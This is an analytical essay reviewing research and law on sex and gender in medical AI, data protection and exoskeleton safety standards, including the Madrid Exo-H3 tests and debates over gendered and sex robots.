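*Deldits* (March 2025) concerned the right to correct data. Hungary had granted asylum to an Iranian transgender man but registered him as female. The Court held that the authority had to correct inaccurate data about his gender identity, and that it could ask for reasonable evidence but not for proof of surgery. A user of X who objects to a wrong label should have at least as strong a claim to correction. But Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues point out that to correct the label, users must give the platform more information about themselves than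 they may have wanted to share.

The Court also said in *Deldits* that whether data are accurate depends on why an organisation holds them. An entry of "female" may therefore be wrong on a transgender man's identity document but still be what a laboratory needs to interpret one of his test results.

### When medical AI should distinguish between patients

In the medicine paper, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues distinguish desirable discrimination, where software adapts to real differences between patients, from undesirable discrimination, where it serves some patients worse. The paper reports no new experiment.

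Their best-known example is the heart attack. They write that the most prominent symptoms are nausea and back pain in women and crushing chest pain in men, so a program based on men's symptoms could miss heart attacks in women. This overstates the difference, because chest pain is the most common symptom in women too, though they more often than men have other symptoms as well. A program that strictly followed the paper's description could miss a heart attack in a woman with chest pain.

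A better example is the blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Healthy women usually have less of it than healthy men. For one widely used test, the upper limit of normal is 16 nanograms per litre for women and 34 for men, so a program that applied the men's limit to everyone would miss some women with heart damage. When Scottish hospitals introduced separate limits in a large trial, they identified many more women with heart damage, but those women's outcomes over the next year did not clearly improve. The medicine paper does not specify whether its rule requires proof that using sex improves detection or proof that it improves outcomes.

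Differences in performance can also come from the training data. In 2020, Agostina Larrazabal and others trained programs to recognise 14 findings, such as a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays from two large American collections. They set the share of women's images in the training data at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and tested each program on women and men separately. Programs did worst on the sex that was missing from their training data. Even when a sex made up a quarter of the images, average performance on that sex was significantly lower than with balanced data.

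An overall score can hide a gap in accuracy between men and women. If a program detects a disease in 90% of affected men and 80% of affected women, and the test group contains three men for every woman, its overall detection rate is 87.5%, which would not alert a hospital to the lower rate for women.

Newer systems have similar problems. In 2025, Yuzhe Yang and others tested an AI model that reads chest X-rays about as well as specialists do. Across five image collections from different countries, it missed disease in disadvantaged groups more often than radiologists did, and the gap was larger for some groups defined by more than one trait, such as black women. The model's internal representation of an image also revealed much about the patient's age, sex and race, so deleting the "sex" field from a patient's record does not guarantee that a program will ignore sex.

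In a 2025 study, Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics tested whether language models summarise care records differently depending on a person's gender, which should make no difference. He took the records of 617 people, changed only the gender in a copy of each, and had the models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma tended to describe the men's health and care needs in more serious terms, so a woman with identical needs might receive less help. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. Developers can evidently avoid this bias, and a hospital or council can test for it before buying a system.

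Tessa Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga found a related weakness in affective computing, which tries to recognise emotions from faces, voices or other signals. In *Towards Affective Computing That Works for Everyone* (2023), they reviewed the datasets used to train these systems and found little diversity in race, sex and gender, age or health. Many datasets did not document these characteristics well enough for anyone to check. Age changes a face, and conditions such as depression can change how people speak and move, so a system trained mainly on healthy young adults may misread an older patient's face as sad. More varied data would help with this, but it would not resolve whether expressions reliably reveal what people feel.

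### Recording sex and gender separately

In the medicine paper, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues call it "nearly impossible" to clearly distinguish the effects of sex from those of gender. Stress, diet and work differ between women and men for social reasons, and these differences have biological effects. Gender can also affect whether someone sees a doctor, how they describe pain and whether the doctor believes them. The researchers conclude that medicine has to consider all these factors together.

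Alice Sullivan, a sociologist at University College London, took a different approach in a review for the British government, published in March 2025. She found that public bodies had often replaced questions about sex with questions about gender, or merged the two, which made records less useful for research and care. She recommended that public bodies collect data on biological sex by default and ask about gender identity separately. Without a separate record of sex, patients can miss screening they need. In England, for example, a transgender man registered with his doctor as male does not automatically receive invitations to cervical screening, even if he still has a cervix.

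These positions conflict less than they seem to. Even if sex and gender influence health together, researchers can study their joint influence only if they record each separately. For that purpose, Sullivan's approach is better than a single merged field, and it fits the definitions in the medicine paper. But birth sex is a rough guide to an individual body. A transgender woman who has taken oestrogen for years may have some blood values in the typical female range, and she still has a prostate. For her treatment, software needs data on her hormones and organs more than it needs either label.

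Recording birth sex as well as gender also reveals who is transgender, which is a good reason to restrict access to the data. How an organisation obtains the information matters too. Trans Safety Network (2026), an advocacy group hostile to the Sullivan review, criticises the review for endorsing surveys in which interviewers record the sex they think they see, as European Social Survey interviewers have done since 2001. Whatever the merits of the group's wider case, these interviewers do much the same as X's software, and asking people avoids the problem.

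### Privacy and the need for sensitive data

The more personal details medical AI uses, the greater the risk to privacy. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues describe four problems. AI can predict things that patients never disclosed or do not know themselves, such as their risk of cancer. If hospitals use wrong predictions in later analyses, the errors can grow. Informed consent is difficult when even the developers cannot foresee what an analysis will find, and a patient who agrees to a check for a minor condition may learn of a serious one. Removing names gives limited protection, because details such as a postcode are often enough to identify someone. Patients also seldom use their rights after a violation, since few know who holds their data or what the law allows them to demand.

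The paper's technical remedies include training data with equal numbers from each group, algorithms designed not to produce discriminatory patterns, finer categories than male and female, and biological markers that do not depend on gender. The last remedy has limits, because a marker such as troponin may look neutral while its normal range differs by sex. As with CVs, equal numbers from each group do not correct past errors, such as doctors missing a diagnosis more often in women.

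To find such errors, developers have to compare results between groups, which requires data that they must minimise under privacy law. This also complicates the rule that sex or gender should be used only where it is proven to matter, because somebody has to collect the data before anyone can prove it. Testing for gender bias is legally easier because the GDPR allows the use of gender data on ordinary legal grounds. Testing for bias against gay patients or an ethnic minority involves special category data and needs an exception.

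Article 10(5) of the AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process special category data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough. They must also secure the data, keep them from other organisations, delete them once the bias is corrected, and record why they needed them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems. But the permission does not oblige patients to disclose anything, and very small groups remain hard to study. Even a survey of more than 1,500 X users included only 86 people categorised as "not cisgender".

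Whether medical software counts as high-risk therefore matters a good deal. The medicine paper notes that the 2021 draft of the AI Act left healthcare off its list of sensitive uses but covered most medical software by another route. The final Act kept that route. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs approval from an outside body, and this makes it high-risk under the AI Act. The final list of sensitive uses also includes software for deciding which emergency patients to treat first. Wellness apps and hospital scheduling tools mostly fall outside both routes, even though a scheduling tool can serve some patients worse than others.

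In December 2025 the Commission proposed changing this arrangement by moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. The Commission could later add similar requirements to the medical device rules, but until then manufacturers would have no direct duty under the AI Act to examine their training data for bias.

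## Whether robots should be designed and certified for different users

A wearable robot can serve some users worse because of its shape, just as medical software can serve some patients worse because of the data behind it. A lower-limb exoskeleton has rigid frames along the legs, usually a support around the trunk, and motors that move the wearer's joints. If the frame does not fit, the motors may push a leg along the wrong path. Fosch-Villaronga and his co-authors therefore treat poor fit as a safety problem as well as an unfair one.

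### Why poor fit is a safety problem

Søraa and Fosch-Villaronga made an early version of the argument in "Exoskeletons for all" (2020), which examined three commercial exoskeletons using published research and manufacturers' data. Manufacturers set limits on users' height, weight and health condition, and tighter limits exclude more people. Søraa and Fosch-Villaronga accept that a single design for most people can make sense to an investor, but they suspect that some design criteria date from a time when engineers thought of machines as a male domain.

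Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2023), in *Accounting for Diversity in Robot Design, Testbeds, and Safety Standardization*, extended the argument to safety rules. An exoskeleton shares control of the body with its wearer, so a bad fit can cause pain, upset the wearer's balance and frighten them. In studies of older people, those who fear falling are more likely to fall later. If a standard ignores differences between users, a robot can pass every test and still be unsafe for some of them. The link between fear and falls is the weakest part of the argument, because the older people in those studies were not wearing robots and may have been afraid because they were already unsteady.

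Research on car crashes gives the general idea some independent support. In 2019 Jason Forman and others at the University of Virginia found that women wearing seat belts had 73% higher odds of serious injury than men in comparable frontal crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety later attributed much of the gap to the cars women drive and the kinds of crash they have, though women still suffered more leg injuries. Even with data on thousands of crashes, researchers struggle to separate the effect of bodily differences from other factors.

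### The tests in Madrid

Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch had far fewer people to study. Their tests were part of PROPELLING, a €60,000 project within EUROBENCH, an EU programme for testing robots. Test centres normally check a robot against a standard, but PROPELLING used robot tests to look for gaps in the standard itself. *Harnessing robot experimentation to optimize the regulatory framing of emerging robot technologies* (Calleja, Drukarch and Fosch-Villaronga, 2022) had proposed a related approach.

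The team spent two weeks at Los Madroños hospital with the Exo-H3, an adjustable exoskeleton with six motorised joints. Three volunteers took part in the first week: a woman aged 18 to 35, a man aged 45 to 60, and a man in his early seventies who had used a wheelchair for about eight years after a stroke paralysed one leg. The team planned for each to walk on a treadmill for around six minutes while sensors recorded heart rate, breathing and sweating. Software used these readings to estimate stress and effort.

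The woman's stress reached the top of the scale shortly after she started, and her effort stayed at its maximum throughout. Even at its widest setting, the robot pressed on her hips and caused slight pain, and it shrieked as she walked. She said before the test that she was not afraid of falling, but afterwards she said she was. The younger man was taller and heavier, yet had none of these problems. The older man could not use the crutches that normally support the wearer. He tried one step, found the robot's walking pattern strange and could not go on, so the team tested him standing still.

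Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch suggest that walking in an exoskeleton might be "significantly more stressful and tiresome for women than for men", based on a comparison of one woman and one man, who also differed in age and build. They draw a similar lesson about older users from a single man who was both older and partly paralysed, so it is impossible to tell whether his age or his paralysis mattered.

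The second week focused on the protective stop, which halts the robot to prevent harm. Stopping is usually safe for a robot arm in a factory, but an exoskeleton that stops halfway up a flight of stairs may make its wearer fall. Eight women and eight men signed up, mostly students and researchers with some link to the programme. They were to stand up, sit down and walk on slopes while the team triggered the stop without saying when. Afterwards, seven said a stop would worry them in a public place, and six said it would worry them while walking. Six felt no risk of falling after a stop, and four were unsure.

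Three of the sixteen could not wear the robot. One man was too broad in the shoulders, back and abdomen. A small woman slipped through the frame. The third person, who was non-binary and recorded as female at birth, had a short trunk and large breasts, and the trunk support would not close. Women with similar breasts but longer trunks could wear it. The testing procedure recorded height, hip width and nine other measurements, but not chest size.

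These failures to fit are the most useful result. The manufacturer, Technaid, advertised the robot as adaptable to different sizes, and three clear exceptions are enough to show that its range was too narrow. They are too few to show how common the problem is. The robot failed to fit three of the 16 volunteers, or 19%, but even if these volunteers were typical of all users, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 46%. They also don't show that the robot excludes women more than men, since it failed to fit one of the eight men and two of the eight people recorded as female.

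Problems in the paper's records add some doubt about its results. The paper reports that 13 people completed the tests, but its table of 13 people's measurements includes the three who could not take part, so the number may have been ten. The table also lists an implausible elbow span of 173 centimetres for someone 160 centimetres tall.

The tests give weaker support to the conclusion about certification. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch write that developers who follow ISO 13482 still create robots that can harm users. But the Exo-H3 is a research platform, and they do not report that it complied with the standard. ISO 13482 also excludes medical robots, which have their own rules, so a stroke patient's experience in a hospital is only indirect evidence about the standard. The tests show what a standard for wearable robots ought to consider, but not that a dangerous product has met the existing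 one.

The work still won Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch the gold medal for research in the EU Product Safety Award in 2023. The jury praised it as an example of gender inclusiveness in standards. The researchers also passed their observations on to Technaid, which was developing the next version of the robot.

There is still little independent evidence. Lorke and Stefanou (2025), in *Improving research and development of wearable assistive and rehabilitation technologies*, searched for studies of how differences between users affect such devices. Out of 765 publications, they found 11 that qualified, four of which Fosch-Villaronga co-wrote. None of the 11 directly measured the effect of such a difference on a wearable device. The review cites a study in which 39% of women abandoned their assistive devices, compared with 23% of men. Poor fit could be part of the reason, but users most often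 said they managed as well or better without the device.

### What the safety standard requires

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014) covers robots meant to improve people's quality of life "irrespective of age or capability". Manufacturers must account for variation in human anatomy when they identify hazards, and consider the typical body sizes of their intended users. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch point out that the standard does not explain how to do either. It has no specific requirements for women, older people, children or pregnant users, although according to its introduction, future editions would include more information on different kinds of people. It also lists loss of balance while moving, and collisions with walls or stairs, as irrelevant to exoskeletons.

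EU legislation is clearer on this point than the standard. The Machinery Directive, under which ISO 13482 became a harmonised standard in 2014, requires manufacturers to reduce discomfort, fatigue and stress by allowing for differences in operators' size, strength and stamina. The case for accounting for different bodies can therefore rest on a safety duty that manufacturers already have, without a new principle of inclusion. The standard is meant to turn that duty into requirements that a laboratory can check.

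Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch propose eight changes. Several would have manufacturers design for different anatomies, especially women's, and for the needs of older people, people with medical conditions and people who walk again after years in a wheelchair. They also propose adding hazards for particular groups to the standard's list, adapting test centres to disabled volunteers, and considering differences in stress when deciding how emergency stops should work. The instructions would also have to state who can safely use the robot.

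That last change would be cheap and easy to enforce, though a manufacturer could comply by declaring its robot suitable only for average adults. Other buyers would at least know that the robot excluded them. The proposals that single out women are less precise than the evidence behind them. In Madrid the difficulty was a combination of chest size and trunk length, and the robot also failed to fit a large man. Requiring manufacturers to state and test the range of trunk lengths, chest depths and hip widths that a robot fits would protect all of these people without assuming that women share one shape.

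The draft revision of the standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), adopts part of this programme. The draft, which went out to vote in August 2024, has a separate chapter on wearable robots that covers loss of balance, collisions, hazards when putting the robot on or taking it off, and joint injuries from movements beyond the wearer's range. The chapter addresses the complaint that the old hazard list overlooked exoskeletons.

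The draft contains less about differences between users. No chapter or clause heading mentions women, older people or body shape, although individual clauses could still contain requirements on fit. The introduction no longer includes the promise of future information on different kinds of people. A footnote tells readers to consider whether the figures in certain other standards suit the intended users, "especially for elderly people and children".

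The draft also defines a "low-power" wearable robot as one that its user can overpower. Whether a robot meets this definition depends on who wears it. The woman in the first Madrid test said she could not have overpowered the Exo-H3, and a frail person might be unable to stop a robot that a young engineer stops easily. To classify such a robot properly, a manufacturer would need to test it with the weakest intended user.

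Fosch-Villaronga joined the drafting committee the year of the vote, so he may have had little time to influence the text. ISO registered a final draft in July 2025 but still listed it as awaiting approval in mid-2026, and the 2014 edition remained current.

### The manufacturer's case for one main design

Manufacturers have good reasons to prefer a single adjustable model. If a new trunk support costs €600,000 to develop and test, that adds €20 per robot for a company that expects to sell 30,000, but €2,000 per robot for one that expects to sell 300. Extra adjustment points also make a robot heavier and give it more parts that can work loose. If a company divides trunk length, chest depth, hip width and leg length into three sizes each, it has 81 combinations to test and cannot recruit volunteers for all of them. A strict rule could therefore keep a helpful product off the market for everyone.

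Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch reply that making a robot adjustable is not enough, because some differences require a different shape. Their evidence about the chest supports this, but the tight hips suggest only that the robot needed a wider range of adjustment. They also object to selling safety as an extra. EXO-LEGS, a project that planned exoskeletons in three versions, reserved walking on slippery ground for the most expensive one, although people with the basic model may also have to walk on wet floors.

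The cost argument weakens as sales rise, and markets for service robots have grown since 2014, according to the British standards body BSI. The argument also depends on the people who do not fit being a minority. But in nursing, a promising market for lifting exoskeletons, most workers are women. Lorke and Stefanou cite a review of exoskeletons for nurses that lists a focus on women's body shape first among desirable features.

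A company also does not need to test every combination of body features. It can declare which bodies its robot fits and test people near the limits, including those with awkward combinations such as a short trunk and a large chest. One purpose of co-design, in which future users help to shape a product, is to find these combinations early. Fosch-Villaronga took up co-design in a 2025 study with Katie Seaborn, a researcher in human–computer interaction. A manufacturer may still decide not to serve everyone. Its safety duty is then to say so clearly, while disability policy has to deal with the people left without a device.

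### Robots that people see as male or female

A robot's shape can also result in unfair treatment, even without physical contact. Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring fairness in service robotics*, argue that this distinguishes robots from other AI, where discussions of bias mostly concern data. They define fairness broadly, as a responsible approach that prevents harm, reduces inequality and upholds rights. They divide it into legal certainty, freedom from discrimination, protection from exploitation, and transparency with accountability. This definition is too broad for an inspector to apply directly, but it is useful because it draws attention to problems that a physical safety test omits, such as the stereotypes that a robot's appearance can reinforce.

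People assign a gender to robots on the basis of slight cues, which designers may supply deliberately or not. A high voice, a name such as Sara, a narrow waist or a job at a reception desk may be enough. In 2012 Friederike Eyssel and Frank Hegel showed 60 people pictures of a robot head with either short or long hair and differently shaped lips. Participants thought the short-haired version was better suited to tasks such as repairing equipment, and the long-haired one to tasks such as childcare. Søraa has argued that a humanoid robot cannot be genderless, because designers and users both bring ideas about human gender to it.

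Fosch-Villaronga's own texts address this question less than one might expect. "Queering machines" is about technology in general. The paper he and his colleagues presented at a 2022 workshop on inclusive human–robot interaction is about exoskeletons. In a 2020 article, he, Poulsen and Oliver Burmeister discuss social robots that could relieve loneliness and depression among older LGBTIQ+ people, but the article is mainly about cybersecurity. They want codes of conduct to make developers and caregivers responsible for keeping such robots secure. Security may matter more to these users than whether the robot sounds male or female, because a robot that talks with someone every day could learn their sexual orientation, and a leak could reveal it to relatives or care staff.

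The British roboticist Alan Winfield opposes gendered robots altogether. He argues that a machine has no gender, so giving it one deceives people, and that designers should make it obvious that a robot is a machine. Probably few users believe that a robot with a woman's voice is a woman, so stereotyping is a better reason to oppose gendered robots than deception. Leaving gender out of the design also may not work because, as Søraa points out, users may assign one themselves.

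A second group of designers would match robots to users' expectations. In a 2014 experiment with 164 participants, Benedict Tay and others found that people responded more favourably to a female healthcare robot and a male security robot than to the reverse. Matching would benefit patients if it made them more willing to accept help. However, in 2020 De'Aira Bryant and others showed 150 people videos of a robot and found that its gender made no significant difference to whether they trusted it to do various jobs.

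Perugia and Lisy (2023), in *Robot’s Gendering Trouble*, reviewed 35 papers, with 3,902 participants, that compared differently gendered versions of the same robot. Overall, a robot's gender did not affect how much people liked or accepted it. Its strongest effect was on stereotyping. This undermines the commercial argument for matching, since a designer who follows stereotypes risks reinforcing them for little gain in acceptance. However, in 60% of the papers the participants were young adults, none reported non-binary participants, and about a third used only videos or pictures, so an older person who lives with a robot for a year may react differently.

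Katie Winkle and others have tried the opposite approach, with a robot that defies expectations. In their 2021 study, a female-presenting robot encouraged girls to study robotics and answered back when someone abused it. Girls found the robot more credible when it answered back, and boys showed less gender bias afterwards. Such a robot still needs a recognisable gender to challenge assumptions about gender, and an immediate reaction does not show that attitudes have changed lastingly. The approach also makes sense mainly where changing attitudes is part of the robot's job, as in a school.

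For most robots, the evidence favours leaving out gender cues that the task does not require, such as the skirt on the hospital robot Sona 2.5. If a robot has to speak, users could choose its voice. Many may still choose voices that fit gender stereotypes, but the manufacturer would no longer choose for everyone. Colour is another cue to consider, since Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues cite experiments in which people attributed worse traits to dark-coloured robots than to white ones that worked identically.

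### Sexual rights and care robots

Designers of sex robots can hardly avoid these questions. Fosch-Villaronga has received an €850,000 Vidi grant from the Dutch Research Council for his project Sex, Care & Robots. Some disabled people cannot have sex or masturbate without help, which care services rarely offer. A robot might give them more independence and privacy, but when Chantal Cox-George and Susan Bewley looked in 2018 for studies of sex robots' effects on health, they found none. The UN disability convention guarantees equal access to sexual and reproductive healthcare but does not mention a right to such a device. "Sex robots and the AI Act", his 2025 article with Rigotti, deals with how EU law would classify the robots, which is a separate question from whether public services should provide them. The main objection comes from campaigners such as the anthropologist Kathleen Richardson,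 who argue that sex robots, most of which imitate women, encourage people to treat women as objects. A care device need not look like a woman, or like a person at all, which would meet much of Richardson's objection. But a care home might still buy one because it costs less than helping residents to meet other people.
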